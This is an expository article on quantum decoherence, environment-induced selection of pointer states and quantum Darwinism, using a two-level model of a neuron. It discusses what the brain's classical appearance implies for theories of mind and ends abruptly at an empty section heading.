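# Decoherence and the classical appearance of the brain

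## What it means for a brain to look classical

Decoherence is the process by which a quantum system's surroundings continually record some of its properties, which makes interference between the alternatives open to the system undetectable. In interference, these alternatives reinforce or cancel one another, much as waves do. The physicist H. Dieter Zeh set out the idea of decoherence in 1970, and Wojciech Zurek and others developed the mathematics in the 1980s (Schlosshauer, *Quantum Decoherence*, 2019). Large objects at ordinary temperatures, including brains, decohere so fast that they look classical. They seem to have one definite arrangement at every moment, as in Newton's physics, although their atoms obey quantum mechanics. Physicists and philosophers disagree about what the brain's classical appearance means for the mind.

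### What an observer finds in a brain

The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined a patient who eats chocolate during brain surgery under local anaesthetic. In the version in *Quantum information theoretic approach to the mind-brain problem* (Georgiev, 2020), the surgeon sees soft, spongy tissue and can also record the electrical activity of single neurons with a microscope and a patch clamp (a fine glass electrode pressed against a cell). The surgeon never finds the taste of chocolate. Nagel used the case to illustrate that experience is private, but it also shows what anyone can observe in a brain.

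Much of that inventory is electrical. A neuron keeps a voltage across its outer membrane, where proteins called ion channels let sodium, potassium or calcium ions through depending on that voltage. The cell stays at rest until the voltage reaches a threshold. It then fires a spike, a brief pulse that runs down the axon, the cell's output fibre, and releases a chemical transmitter onto other neurons. In the pyramidal cells that make up over 70 per cent of the neurons in the cortex, the threshold is about −55 millivolts at the start of the axon. On the standard account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Approaches to Consciousness* (2004), a mental representation correlates with the activity of an assembly of several thousand coupled neurons, and most models of such assemblies use no quantum theory.

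These data are definite, in that a spike either occurred in a given millisecond or did not. A technician can copy the recording any number of times without altering it, and a second electrode on the same cell will show the same spikes. Zurek (2022), in *Quantum Theory of the Classical*, treats this kind of agreement as the mark of objective classical reality. Many initially ignorant observers can find out the state of a classical system without disturbing it, and their records match. A record here is a stable physical trace, correlated with the value of some property, that anyone can read and copy without destroying.

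Single atoms and electrons do not allow this, and brains are made of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry considers it beyond reasonable doubt that quantum events occur and have effects in the brain, as they do elsewhere in matter. The controversy is over whether these events matter for the brain activity that accompanies mental life.

### A neuron as a two-level system

The simplest quantum system has two levels. The usual example is an electron's spin, which is always found to be either "up" or "down" when measured along any axis. The same mathematics can represent a neuron that either fires or does not. This is a drastic simplification, because a firing neuron can have an enormous number of microscopic arrangements, but the same definitions apply to larger systems.

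Write |F⟩ for the state in which the neuron fires and |R⟩ for the state in which it rests. An isolated quantum system has a state vector, a mathematical object that describes it fully, and for this neuron the general form is

|ψ⟩ = α|F⟩ + β|R⟩, with |α|² + |β|² = 1.

The complex numbers α and β are amplitudes. When neither is zero, the state is a superposition of firing and resting. The state vector changes over time according to the Schrödinger equation. Because this equation is linear, each part of a superposition evolves as it would alone, and the full state is the sum of the evolved parts.

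An observable is a measurable property, represented mathematically by an operator. McKeever and Nazir (2026), in *An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, point out that the word does not imply a conscious observer. Let Z be the observable for whether the neuron fires, with the value +1 for |F⟩ and −1 for |R⟩. The Born rule gives the probability of an outcome as the squared size of the overlap between the state vector and the state for that outcome, so the neuron fires with probability |α|² and rests with probability |β|². An ideal measurement leaves the system in the state corresponding to the result, so repeating the measurement immediately gives the same result.

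Z corresponds to spin along the z axis. Spin along the x axis corresponds to a different observable, X, whose two definite states are

|+⟩ = (|F⟩ + |R⟩)/√2 and |−⟩ = (|F⟩ − |R⟩)/√2.

As a matrix, Z has the rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), while X has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The order of multiplication matters, because ZX has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), while XZ has the same entries with the signs reversed. Their commutator, ZX − XZ, equals 2iY, where Y is the matrix for spin along the third axis. Because this is not zero, Z and X do not commute, and no state of a spin gives both of them a definite value. For a neuron, where Z represents firing or not firing, a definite value of either Z or X makes both values of the other equally likely.

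Commuting observables can all have definite values at the same time. Whether one neuron fires and whether its neighbour fires are commuting observables, since they concern different systems. An image of tissue depends on the positions of atoms and a voltage depends on the positions of charges, so these commute as well. Ion currents involve velocities, which do not commute with positions, but Planck's constant sets the limit on how precisely both can be known, and no electrode is nearly precise enough to reach that limit. For practical purposes, everything on the surgeon's screen therefore belongs to one compatible set. No laboratory has an instrument that measures anything like X on a whole neuron.

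### Superposition and ignorance

A neuron in the state α|F⟩ + β|R⟩ is different from one that is either firing or resting without anyone knowing which. The two-level neuron is enough to show why.

Suppose one experimenter prepares a neuron in the state |+⟩. Another tosses a fair coin, prepares |F⟩ for heads and |R⟩ for tails, and keeps the result secret. An electrode will find a spike half the time in both cases. Repeated measurements of X distinguish the two preparations, because |+⟩ gives +1 every time, while the neuron prepared by coin toss gives +1 and −1 equally often.

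The superposition and the hidden coin give different probabilities for the result −1 because we square the amplitudes at different stages. For the superposition, the amplitude for −1 through firing is (1/√2)(1/√2) = 1/2, and the amplitude through resting is (1/√2)(−1/√2) = −1/2. We add these before squaring, and they sum to zero, so −1 never occurs. This cancellation is interference. For the hidden coin, only one of the routes exists on each run, so we square the amplitude for each route and then average, which gives −1 a probability of 1/2.

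Physicists write both cases as a density matrix, a table with a row and a column for each alternative. The diagonal entries are the probabilities of firing and resting. The off-diagonal entries measure the coherence between the alternatives, which interference requires. For |+⟩ all four entries are 1/2, whereas for the hidden coin the diagonal entries are 1/2 and the others are zero.

Whether a state is a superposition depends on the set of alternatives used to describe it. A neuron in the state |F⟩ is not in a superposition of firing and resting, but |F⟩ equals (|+⟩ + |−⟩)/√2, an equal superposition of the two values of X. Georgiev (2021), in *Quantum Information in Neural Systems*, calls it meaningless to ask whether superpositions are present without first specifying the set of alternatives. The fair-coin mixture has zero off-diagonal entries whichever set we choose.

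### Entanglement and the reduced state

Now let an electrode interact with the neuron. Give the electrode two states of its own, |silent⟩ and |click⟩, and suppose that it clicks if and only if the neuron fires. Zurek, in *Decoherence and the Transition from Quantum to Classical*, works through the same case with a spin and a one-bit detector. Since the Schrödinger equation is linear, the interaction takes

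(α|F⟩ + β|R⟩)|silent⟩ to α|F⟩|click⟩ + β|R⟩|silent⟩.

Unless α or β is zero, the result does not factor into one state vector for the neuron and another for the electrode, so the two are entangled.

Averaging over the electrode gives the neuron's reduced state, a density matrix that, as Schlosshauer shows, is enough to calculate the statistics of every possible measurement on the neuron alone. Its diagonal entries are still |α|² and |β|². The off-diagonal entries are αβ* (the asterisk marks a complex conjugate) and its conjugate, each now multiplied by the overlap between |click⟩ and |silent⟩. If the electrode's two states are perfectly distinguishable, the overlap is zero and these interference terms vanish. If the electrode only partly distinguishes firing from resting, the interference is weaker but still present. This happens whether or not anyone looks at the electrode. Ions, water molecules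 and photons around a real neuron can have the same effect. Physicists call an observable a pointer observable if such surroundings monitor it without disturbing it.

The neuron's reduced state now has the same form as the density matrix for a hidden coin, but it does not follow that the neuron has either fired or not. McKeever and Nazir distinguish a proper mixture, which reflects ignorance about which state someone prepared, from an improper mixture, which arises from entanglement with something left out of the description. *What classicality?* (2010) makes this point about decoherence in particular, arguing that we cannot infer from a reduced state that one of the alternatives is already actual in the system.

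Measurements can in principle distinguish classical correlation from entanglement. Zurek illustrates classical correlation with a coin split into two halves and sealed in two envelopes. Each half is already heads or tails, and opening one envelope reveals what the other contains. If the neuron and electrode were correlated in this way, with equal odds of firing and resting, measuring X on the neuron and the corresponding observable on the electrode would give matching results half the time. For the entangled pair with α = β = 1/√2, the results match every time, because the joint state can also be written as a pairing of |+⟩ with |+⟩ and |−⟩ with |−⟩. The joint state therefore does not determine whether the electrode has recorded Z or X.

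Such correlations do not appear in the reduced states, so knowing the reduced state of every part may not be enough to determine the state of the whole. Georgiev illustrates this with two maximally entangled spins. Whether their results along z always agree or always disagree, the individual spins have the same reduced states.

### Why records can be copied and unknown quantum states cannot

In *A single quantum cannot be cloned*, Wootters and Zurek (1982) published what physicists now call the no-cloning theorem, which states that no physical process can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. In a later article, *The no-cloning theorem*, Wootters and Zurek (2025) trace this restriction to the superposition principle. The reasoning is short for the two-level neuron.

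Imagine a machine that copies firing and resting correctly. It takes |F⟩|blank⟩ to |F⟩|F⟩ and |R⟩|blank⟩ to |R⟩|R⟩. Feed it α|F⟩ + β|R⟩, and linearity fixes the output as

α|F⟩|F⟩ + β|R⟩|R⟩.

Two true copies would be the product of α|F⟩ + β|R⟩ with itself, which contains the terms αβ|F⟩|R⟩ and αβ|R⟩|F⟩ that the machine's output lacks. The output matches this product only if α or β is zero. Otherwise the machine has produced an entangled pair, and neither member is in the original state. A different machine could copy |+⟩ and |−⟩ correctly, but it would fail on |F⟩ and |R⟩. To choose the right machine, an experimenter must already know which set of alternatives the state belongs to.

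Zurek proves something more general, which covers imperfect copies too. Suppose two states s₁ and s₂ of a system each leave a trace, e₁ or e₂, in something else while remaining undisturbed themselves. Evolution under the Schrödinger equation preserves overlaps, and it follows that

⟨s₁|s₂⟩ (1 − ⟨e₁|e₂⟩) = 0.

If the traces differ at all, the second factor is nonzero, so the first must be zero. The states s₁ and s₂ then have zero overlap, meaning they are orthogonal, so a suitable measurement can tell them apart with certainty. Cloning is the special case in which the traces overlap exactly as much as the originals do.

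A neuron's firing and resting states are orthogonal, so any number of electrodes, files and photographs can record a spike without changing it. Barnum, Caves and colleagues extend the no-cloning theorem to density matrices in *Noncommuting mixed states cannot be broadcast*. Broadcasting requires less than cloning, because the two resulting systems may be correlated as long as each, taken separately, is in the original state. A pair of possible states can be broadcast if and only if their density matrices commute.

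This explains how brain data can be public even if everything in the brain is quantum. It also limits what the data contain. The states |+⟩ and |−⟩ both produce a spike in half of recordings and silence in the other half, so no number of spike recordings could distinguish a supply of neurons in one state from a supply in the other. An experimenter would have to measure X to tell them apart. Even that would not be enough to identify the unknown state of a single neuron, because one measurement yields one value and leaves the neuron in the corresponding state.

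### The measurement problem and the question about the mind

Applying the Schrödinger equation to the neuron, the electrode and the surgeon who reads it gives a superposition of the surgeon having seen a spike and having seen none, yet any surgeon reports one or the other. Textbooks add a separate rule, collapse, by which a measurement replaces the superposition with a single outcome, whose probability the Born rule gives. They do not explain why measurement, itself a physical interaction, should follow its own law. McKeever and Nazir divide this measurement problem into four questions: why outcomes fall into familiar alternatives such as positions, why nobody sees interference between large-scale alternatives, why observers agree, and why a single outcome occurs at all. They judge that decoherence and its extensions answer the first three questions but not the fourth.

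Theories of the mind differ over how to fill that remaining gap. On one view, the mind consists of classical records in the brain, and a person perceives a single outcome because the records that make up that person contain only one. Zurek explains the appearance of collapse in a similar way. Georgiev instead identifies the mind with a quantum state of the brain and treats the anatomy and the spikes as the outcomes of measurements on it. Others hold that decoherence can account for experience only with an addition, such as the gravitational collapse that Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff link to elementary conscious acts.

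## How the environment selects the observables that leave records

Decoherence theory extends the calculation for a single electrode to the neuron's environment, meaning everything else that interacts with the neuron. It also shows why only some observables leave lasting traces there.

### How interference shrinks

Let the neuron start in α|F⟩ + β|R⟩. Suppose the interaction leaves firing and resting as they are, but puts the environment in the state |E_F⟩ if the neuron fires and |E_R⟩ if it rests. As with the electrode, the two become entangled, and their joint state is

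α|F⟩|E_F⟩ + β|R⟩|E_R⟩.

The neuron's reduced state then has the rows

(|α|², αβ*r) and (α*βr*, |β|²), where r = ⟨E_R|E_F⟩.

The off-diagonal entries are multiplied by r, the overlap between the two environmental states. If the neuron started in |+⟩ and r is real, measuring X gives −1 with probability (1 − r)/2. This probability is zero when the environment has not responded (r = 1) and rises to one half, the same as for the hidden coin, when r is 0.

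If the environment consists of many particles that start out uncorrelated and do not interact with each other, r is the product of the overlaps for the individual particles. *Double-Exponential Quasi-Orthogonality* (Svozil, 2026) points out that r then falls exponentially with the number of particles, provided a fixed share of them have overlaps below some value smaller than 1. Many weak interactions can therefore remove interference as thoroughly as a single strong one.

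In *Decoherence, Einselection, and the Quantum Origins of the Classical*, Zurek calculates how r changes over time in a model where a two-state system interacts with N spins. Each spin turns one way if the system is in its first state and the opposite way if it is in its second. A spin that starts in an equal superposition of up and down contributes a factor of cos 2gt to r, where g is the strength of its coupling to the system and t is the time. With only one such spin, interference disappears at t = π/4g and returns to full strength, with its sign reversed, at twice that time. With many spins of different coupling strengths, the factors almost never return to full size together, and the average of |r|² is about 2⁻ᴺ, or roughly 10⁻³⁰ for 100 spins. A spin that starts out definitely up or definitely down does not reduce the interference, because the interaction changes only its phase and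 the spin keeps no record of the system's state.

Noise can also suppress interference, but for a different reason. A stray field might shift the relative phase of |F⟩ and |R⟩ by an unknown amount on each run, so that the off-diagonal entries average to zero over many runs. The neuron would still have its own state vector on each run, and anyone who knew the field could reverse the shift. Techniques such as spin echo reverse such shifts in magnetic resonance experiments. In decoherence, information about the system has passed into the environment, so knowing the environment's initial state is not enough to undo the effect. Zurek describes noise as the environment disturbing the system, and decoherence as the system disturbing the environment.

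### The pointer condition

For a neuron and an electrode on their own, with α = β, the joint state leaves open whether the electrode has recorded Z or X. An environment that interacts with the electrode removes this ambiguity. The three-way state is

α|F⟩|click⟩|e₁⟩ + β|R⟩|silent⟩|e₀⟩.

If e₁ and e₀ are orthogonal, only the correlation with firing and resting survives. Clicks still match spikes every time, but the results for X on the neuron and the corresponding observable on the electrode now match only half the time, as they would for a coin split between two envelopes.

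This happened because the environment responded to the difference between |click⟩ and |silent⟩, and not to the difference between some other pair of electrode states. The interaction determines which pair it is. Physicists represent the energy of the interaction by an operator, H_int, which enters the Schrödinger equation and governs how the two systems change together. Zurek's condition for A to be a pointer observable is

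H_int A − A H_int = 0.

If an observable A commutes with the interaction Hamiltonian H_int, a state with a definite value of A keeps that value however long the interaction lasts. For the environment to record the value, H_int must also depend on A. Otherwise the environment would respond in the same way to every value.

In the two-level case, the simplest interaction that meets the condition is the product of Z and some operator B on the environment. This interaction pushes the environment one way when the neuron fires and the opposite way when it rests, so |F⟩ and |R⟩ survive while |+⟩ becomes entangled. If the interaction were instead the product of X and B, |+⟩ and |−⟩ would survive, and a neuron in the state |F⟩ would lose its definite value of Z. The two pairs are mathematically equivalent as bases for a two-level system, so firing and resting are special only because of how neurons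 interact with other matter.

Zurek calls this selection einselection, short for environment-induced superselection. A superselection rule forbids superpositions of certain states. Einselection has nearly the same effect without any new law, because superpositions of pointer states remain possible but lose their detectable interference within a decoherence time.

Pointer states keep their identity and their correlations with other systems during the interaction with the environment, whatever state the system started in. They can't be found reliably by looking for the set of alternatives that makes the off-diagonal entries of the system's density matrix zero. Such a set always exists, but Zurek warns that it depends on the system's initial state and changes over time. For example, just before the environment acts on a neuron in the state |+⟩, this method selects |+⟩ and |−⟩, which are about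 to decohere.

### The predictability sieve

The pointer condition rarely holds exactly, because most systems also change on their own. A pendulum's position may commute with its interaction with the air, but the pendulum swings, so a state with a definite position does not keep that position. In *Preferred Observables, Predictability, Classicality, and the Environment-Induced Decoherence*, Zurek proposes a ranking for such cases, which he calls the predictability sieve.

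The procedure starts with every state vector the system could have and lets each one interact with the environment for the same length of time, which usually entangles the two. It then calculates the entropy of the system's reduced state ρ, −Tr(ρ log ρ), which is zero for a state vector and grows as the state becomes more mixed. Finally, it ranks the initial states by how much entropy they gained. Those that gained the least are the most predictable, and so the best candidates for classical states.

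For a two-level neuron whose environment records Z perfectly, |F⟩ and |R⟩ gain no entropy, while |+⟩ gains one bit, the maximum. A superposition with a 90 per cent chance of firing gains 0.47 bits. An exact pointer observable therefore always ranks first, so the original condition is a special case of the sieve.

The sieve requires choosing how long the system evolves and where on the list states stop counting as classical. The evolution has to last much longer than the decoherence time but much less than the time the system takes to reach thermal equilibrium. Zurek expects the top of the list to be much the same for any time within that range. He considers the cutoff for classical states subjective. He also allows that other reasonable criteria might select different states, but hopes the differences become negligible for large objects.

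For a particle under heavy friction, the most predictable states have narrowly defined positions. A lightly damped pendulum or spring converts position into momentum every quarter of a cycle, so a state that is narrow only in position soon spreads out. For these systems, the sieve favours coherent states, which are wave packets localised in both position and momentum that nearly follow the path Newton's laws predict.

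### Why anatomy and voltage leave records

Position is special because the forces between particles depend almost entirely on how far apart they are. The electrical energy of two ions, for instance, depends on the distance between them. An interaction energy that depends only on positions commutes with position, so it satisfies the pointer condition for position and for anything calculated from positions. It does not commute with momentum, or with an observable whose definite states are superpositions of two distant arrangements.

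Zurek illustrates this with a particle coupled to a warm field. The off-diagonal entry that links positions x and x′ shrinks by the factor

exp[−ηk_BT(x − x′)²t/ħ²],

where η measures the friction, k_BT is the thermal energy and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The distance appears squared, so interference between positions two nanometres apart disappears four times as fast as interference between positions one nanometre apart. The decoherence time is about

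τ = (1/γ)(λ/Δx)²,

where 1/γ is the time friction takes to slow the particle, Δx is the separation and λ is the particle's thermal wavelength, which is tiny for heavy objects. If the separation is a thousand times the thermal wavelength, interference disappears a million times faster than friction acts. The model makes simplifying assumptions that Zurek describes as not quite realistic, and a decoherence time for neural tissue requires the tissue's own charges, distances and temperature.

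A firing neuron and a resting one have ions in different places, because a spike begins when sodium ions cross the membrane, so nearby ions and water molecules feel different forces. These forces depend on the distribution of charge, which the voltage summarizes. Light also scatters from a cell according to where its membranes and organelles are. Properties such as anatomy and voltage therefore leave records in the environment. An observable X that is definite only in a superposition of the two arrangements of ions requires a fixed phase relation between them, and forces that depend on distance rapidly destroy that relation.

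This also explains why experimenters measure the observables they do. If someone managed to measure X on a whole neuron, they could not use the result to predict the outcome of a repeat measurement made more than a decoherence time later. Zurek argues that observers who want useful records have to measure what the environment monitors. They usually do this by intercepting a small part of the environment, such as the light that reaches a microscope.

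### Many records of the same alternative

An environment can suppress interference without holding a readable record, so the quality of the records has to be calculated separately. In Zurek's spin model, an environmental spin in a completely random state contributes the same factor, cos 2gt, to the interference term as one in an equal superposition. But the random spin stays just as random after the interaction, whichever state the system was in, so no measurement on it can reveal anything about the system. Svozil shows that a completely random environment can, on average, suppress interference more strongly than one with a definite state vector, while holding no record.

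An environment might consist of 1,000 particles that each start in a definite state and interact weakly with the neuron. If each particle's states for firing and resting have an overlap of 0.99, the remaining interference is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. In a million measurements of X on neurons prepared in |+⟩, the result −1 would appear on average about 20 fewer times than for the hidden coin. Chance alone shifts such a count by about 500, so the difference would be undetectable.

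A single particle is very poor evidence of what the neuron did. When two alternatives are equally likely and their traces overlap by c, the best possible measurement picks the wrong one with probability

½[1 − √(1 − c²)].

For c = 0.99, the probability of error with one particle is 43 per cent, hardly better than guessing. The two states of a group of 300 particles have an overlap of only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, which reduces the error to 0.06 per cent. Three observers could each measure a separate group of 300 and identify the alternative with about 99.9 per cent accuracy, without touching the neuron or consulting one another. All three would be right about 99.8 per cent of the time.

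Zurek's name for this explanation of agreement between observers is quantum Darwinism. Pointer states survive contact with the environment and leave many copies of information about themselves, much as successful organisms leave many descendants. The usual measure of what part of the environment contains is its mutual information with the system,

I = H(system) + H(fragment) − H(both together),

where H is entropy in bits. Tran, Tran and Ho (2026), in *Quantum Darwinism through apparatus-mediated environmental recording*, derive an exact formula for identical, independent particles and a system that starts in an equal superposition. Let h(c) be the entropy of an equal mixture of two states with overlap c, so that h falls from 1 bit at c = 0 to zero at c = 1. If each of N particles has overlap γ, a fragment of m particles has mutual information

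I(m) = h(γᴺ) + h(γᵐ) − h(γᴺ⁻ᵐ).

Putting γ = 0.99 and N = 1,000 into the formula gives these values:

| Particles read | Overlap of their two states | Chance of naming the wrong alternative | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 43% | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 3.5% | 0.90 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 0.06% | 1.00 |
| 700 | 0.0009 | 0.00002% | 1.00 |
| 900 | 0.0001 | under 0.00001% | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | under 0.00001% | 2.00 |

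The mutual information rises quickly to 1 bit, the full information about whether the neuron fired, and stays there over a wide range of fragment sizes. On this plateau, as it is called in quantum Darwinism, additional particles only confirm what an observer could already work out. Redundancy is the number of fragments that each hold enough information. If 90 per cent of a bit is enough, a fragment needs 100 particles, and the redundancy is 1,000/100 = 10.

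The rise to 2 bits at the end comes instead from the final term in the formula, the entropy of the particles that the observer did not collect, which reaches zero only when none are missing. An observer can learn at most 1 bit about firing. The remainder is quantum discord, the part of the correlation that goes beyond information about the pointer observable. It includes the phase relation between firing and resting, which still exists but is now a joint property of the neuron and all 1,000 particles. Even an experimenter who controlled the neuron and 700 of the particles would find interference at only 5 per cent of its original strength, because of the 300 left out.

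### The 2025 superconducting-circuit experiment

In *Observation of quantum Darwinism and the origin of classicality with superconducting circuits* (2025), Zhu, Salice and colleagues tested these predictions on a quantum processor whose qubits are electrical circuits that behave as controllable two-level systems. The qubits kept their energy for about 130 microseconds, and two-qubit operations had a fidelity of about 99.8 per cent.

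In one 12-qubit experiment, the team prepared a two-qubit system in an equal superposition of |00⟩ and |11⟩ and used the other ten qubits as its environment. Each environmental qubit interacted with the system through an operation of randomly chosen strength and direction, so it recorded the system's state imperfectly. The team then measured the environment and reconstructed the system's state for each pattern of results. These states were widely scattered with two environmental qubits, but gathered around |00⟩ and |11⟩ as the number rose to six and then ten. Adding up the readings from a fragment of the environment was enough to identify which of the two states the system was in, and larger fragments gave a clearer signal. The team discarded runs in which errors had taken the system outside these two states and their superpositions.

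Researchers measured the information directly in a nine-qubit version, with one system qubit, four environmental qubits that interacted with it, and four more that disturbed the environment by an adjustable amount. They reconstructed the density matrix of the system and its environment from measurements along many combinations of axes. With the best copying and no disturbance, a single environmental qubit held about 1 bit of information about the system, and two or three qubits held no more. This plateau at 1 bit also survived small departures from these settings. All four qubits together gave 1.83 bits, against an ideal value of 2, and discord stayed near zero until the fragment included all four.

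The experiment confirms that the Schrödinger equation produces redundant records when the interactions have the right form. Zhu and colleagues chose that form by programming operations that left the pointer states undisturbed, so the results do not show how often such interactions occur in nature. They also do not explain why a run has a single outcome.

### Where redundancy is harder to obtain

The ions and water molecules in brain tissue constantly collide with one another, whereas the simplest models of quantum Darwinism assume that the parts of the environment do not interact. *Modelling quantum measurement dynamics* (2026) simulates an impurity surrounded by particles that hop between sites. In some cases, interactions among the particles scramble the information so much that an observer would need access to a large part of the environment to learn the impurity's position. In another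 case, some redundancy survives despite the interactions.

Strasberg (2026) argues in *Redundant Records of the Past* that perfect quantum Darwinism requires finely tuned interactions, which most physical systems lack. An environment can therefore decohere a neuron very effectively even if no individual molecule in that environment holds a readable copy of the neuron's state.

Strasberg also questions whether records must match the present state of a system. Dinosaur bones are records of animals that no longer exist. In a photodetector, one photon sets off a cascade that ends in a large electric current, and by then the photon is gone. His definition requires only that many present records agree about a past event, a condition that more kinds of interaction can meet. This definition suits neural recordings well, since a spike lasts about a millisecond and the file that describes it may last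 for years.

A plateau is not enough to establish objectivity either. *Environment Alignment and Redundant Record Formation in Imperfect-CNOT Quantum Darwinism* (2026) notes that mutual information alone does not separate classical records from other correlations, so its analysis, like that of Zhu and colleagues, calculates the classical part separately. Even classical information may be inaccessible in practice. Scattered light is the standard example of quantum Darwinism, but Strasberg points out that the main calculations apply to objects much smaller than the wavelength of light. For such objects, the photons carry the information in tiny phase differences that a human eye cannot detect. The brightness and colour of ordinary objects are much easier to see, and Strasberg attributes the redundancy of this information at least partly to the objects' size.

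Most data about neurons also reach observers through an instrument. Tran and colleagues model this arrangement with an apparatus that first becomes correlated with the system and then interacts with the environment, which never touches the system. Without noise, fragments of the environment hold exactly as much information about the pointer observable as they would after direct contact with the system. If the environmental copies become corrupted independently, an observer can compensate by reading more of them. But if the apparatus flips from one state to the other during recording, the copies made afterwards all contain the same error. Likewise, if an electrode misses a spike, every copy of its recording will omit that spike.

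### Whether decoherence fixes a unique pointer basis

In *Does Decoherence Select the Pointer Basis of a Quantum Meter?*, Kofman and Kurizki (2022) argue that the environment leaves observers more choice of basis than Zurek's account suggests. A basis is a complete set of orthogonal alternatives, such as |click⟩ and |silent⟩. In their analysis, a system becomes correlated with a meter, the environment decoheres the meter in one basis, and an observer can then read the meter in any basis.

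Suppose the observer reads the electrode in a tilted basis. One of its states is mostly |click⟩, with a squared overlap of 0.9, and the other is mostly |silent⟩ to the same degree. If the neuron fires with probability 0.3, the mostly-click result occurs with probability

(0.9 × 0.3) + (0.1 × 0.7) = 0.34.

An observer who knows the tilt can recover the probability of firing exactly from the tilted readings over many identically prepared runs, since (0.34 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.3. This works even though decoherence took place in a different basis. It is a generalized measurement of the neuron, in which a result may only shift the odds between the alternatives, whereas the more familiar projective measurement identifies one of them with certainty.

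If the basis is fully tilted, so that each of its states overlaps equally with |click⟩ and |silent⟩, each result occurs half the time whatever the neuron does. Kofman and Kurizki find that decoherence can make the reading more accurate. If it occurs in a basis halfway between the original and the fully tilted one, the reading correctly identifies firing or resting 75 per cent of the time, rather than 50.

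They conclude that decoherence reflects the limits of an observer's resources and is not a fundamental mechanism of selection. Their mathematics supports a narrower claim, that every basis that gives any information gives it about the same observable of the system, the one that the original interaction correlated with the meter. An observer who changes how they read the electrode still learns about firing and resting, and never about X. When the original correlation and the decoherence share a basis, as they do for |click⟩ and |silent⟩, that basis is also the only one that gives a projective measurement. In any other basis, a single result can be wrong about the run that produced it, and it takes many runs to find the probabilities. A surgeon who wants to know whether a particular neuron just fired has to use the basis that the environment leaves undisturbed.

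## The view that the mind is made of classical records

The environment monitors the brain of a surgeon reading an electrode as closely as it monitors the electrode. If decoherence selects the states in which a brain can store memories, the brain is classical for the person who has it as well as for anyone who examines it. Zurek and the physicist Max Tegmark defend views of this kind.

### Memory as part of the observer

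Zurek calls his version the existential interpretation. Suppose the surgeon remembers the result of the recording in neurons with two states, |spike⟩ and |silence⟩. The environment acts on these neurons as it does on the electrode, so after a decoherence time only |spike⟩ and |silence⟩ can stay reliably correlated with what the patient's neuron did. The joint state of patient, surgeon and environment then has one term for each memory. Each term is a branch, one of the alternatives in a decohered superposition, and evolves almost independently of the others.

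When the surgeon recalls the result, other neurons copy the memory. The Schrödinger equation is linear, so this copying happens separately in each branch. The surgeon remembers a spike in one branch and silence in the other, and never remembers both.

Zurek concludes that what the observer knows "is inseparable from what the observer is". A memory is a physical state of the person who has it, so a surgeon who saw a spike differs physically from one who saw none. He thinks that imagining someone perceiving what their records do not contain is as inconsistent as imagining the same person with different DNA. On this account, collapse is how branching appears to an observer whose records belong to a single branch. In his 2022 review, Zurek adds that all the evidence such an observer gathers later, including other people's records, will agree with the first reading.

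*Decoherence, the measurement problem, and interpretations of quantum mechanics* classes this view as an Everett-type interpretation. The physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 that collapse never occurs and every branch continues, but he did not explain which alternatives form the branches. According to Zurek, they are the alternatives that an observer's memory can retain despite decoherence.

Zurek calls observers "aware" of what is in their memory in the modest sense that they can readily consult it. He assumes that consciousness, however poorly understood, reflects physical processes in the brain. It follows that thoughts are not secret in principle, because the environment holds many copies of the information in a person's neurons, though nobody can decipher them at present.

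Zurek (1998) speculates in *Decoherence, Einselection, and the Existential Interpretation (the Rough Guide)* that an observer who processed information as a quantum computer does might perceive superpositions of branches that are inaccessible to people. The restriction on human perception would then come from the way brains store information, not from a general law about minds. However, the no-cloning theorem would prevent such an observer from writing down an arbitrary quantum memory, or describing it to someone else, while keeping the original.

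*Quantum mechanics from five physical assumptions* (2011) makes the stronger claim that if an observer is just a quantum system entangled with whatever it observes, its final state cannot serve as an ordinary memory, because quantum states cannot be cloned. Its remedy is either to leave observers out of the theory or to invoke decoherence, at the observer's boundary or inside it. The claim goes too far as stated, since a quantum system can store and copy |spike⟩ and |silence⟩. No-cloning excludes only a memory with no fixed set of alternatives. *Information contents and architectural requirements of observer "ready" states* (2009) more carefully describes the observer as a classical virtual machine running on a quantum system, much as a program runs on a chip.

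### Subject, object and environment

Most treatments of decoherence divide the world into a system and its environment. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, adds a third part, the subject, which consists only of the degrees of freedom (the independent ways a system can vary) that correspond to the observer's perceptions, thoughts and emotions. The object consists of the degrees of freedom the observer is studying, such as the position of a pointer. Everything else is environment, including most of the observer's body and brain. When a physicist looks at an instrument, nearly all of their roughly 10²⁸ combined degrees of freedom count as environment.

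Each pair of parts interacts, and the effects differ. For example, a spin in an equal superposition of up and down has zero entropy until contact with the environment decoheres it and raises its entropy to one bit. The subject then looks at the spin and becomes happy if it is up and sad if it is down. This leaves an equal mixture of a happy subject with an up spin and a sad subject with a down spin. For each of these subjects, the spin's entropy is zero again.

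Tegmark focuses mainly on how the subject interacts with the environment. He imagines someone who counts silently to three and then makes a snap decision to smile or frown. If only the subject's internal dynamics mattered, the decision might produce the state (|smile⟩ + |frown⟩)/√2. But he calculates that such states decohere at least ten orders of magnitude faster than people think or speak, so the superposition is lost while it is still forming. Shielding an observed object from its environment would not help, because decoherence in the brain would happen before the sensory nerves had finished transmitting the signal.

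He therefore concludes that researchers should model cognition classically, adding a random number generator if they need to reproduce the unpredictability of branching. Unlike a planet in orbit, however, a firing neuron dissipates energy about as quickly as it changes state, so the stable units are more likely to be patterns of firing across many cells. He compares these patterns to the contents of a computer's memory, which follow rules very different from the physics of the circuits. He also uses them to answer the argument that only quantum coherence could unify experience across a whole brain, since a classical pattern can belong to a whole system, as a vibration belongs to an entire guitar string.

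Tegmark extends the argument to undiscovered quantum processes. If different firing patterns correspond to different perceptions, he argues, then even a long-lived quantum state in the brain would decohere as soon as it communicated with neurons to create conscious experience. This is less secure than the rest of his case, because communication destroys interference between the alternatives it distinguishes, but not before it occurs. A quantum computer, for example, stays coherent while it calculates and passes its answer to ordinary electronics at the end. A quantum process in constant contact with neurons could not stay coherent, but one that made contact only occasionally might.

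### Why an agent needs copies

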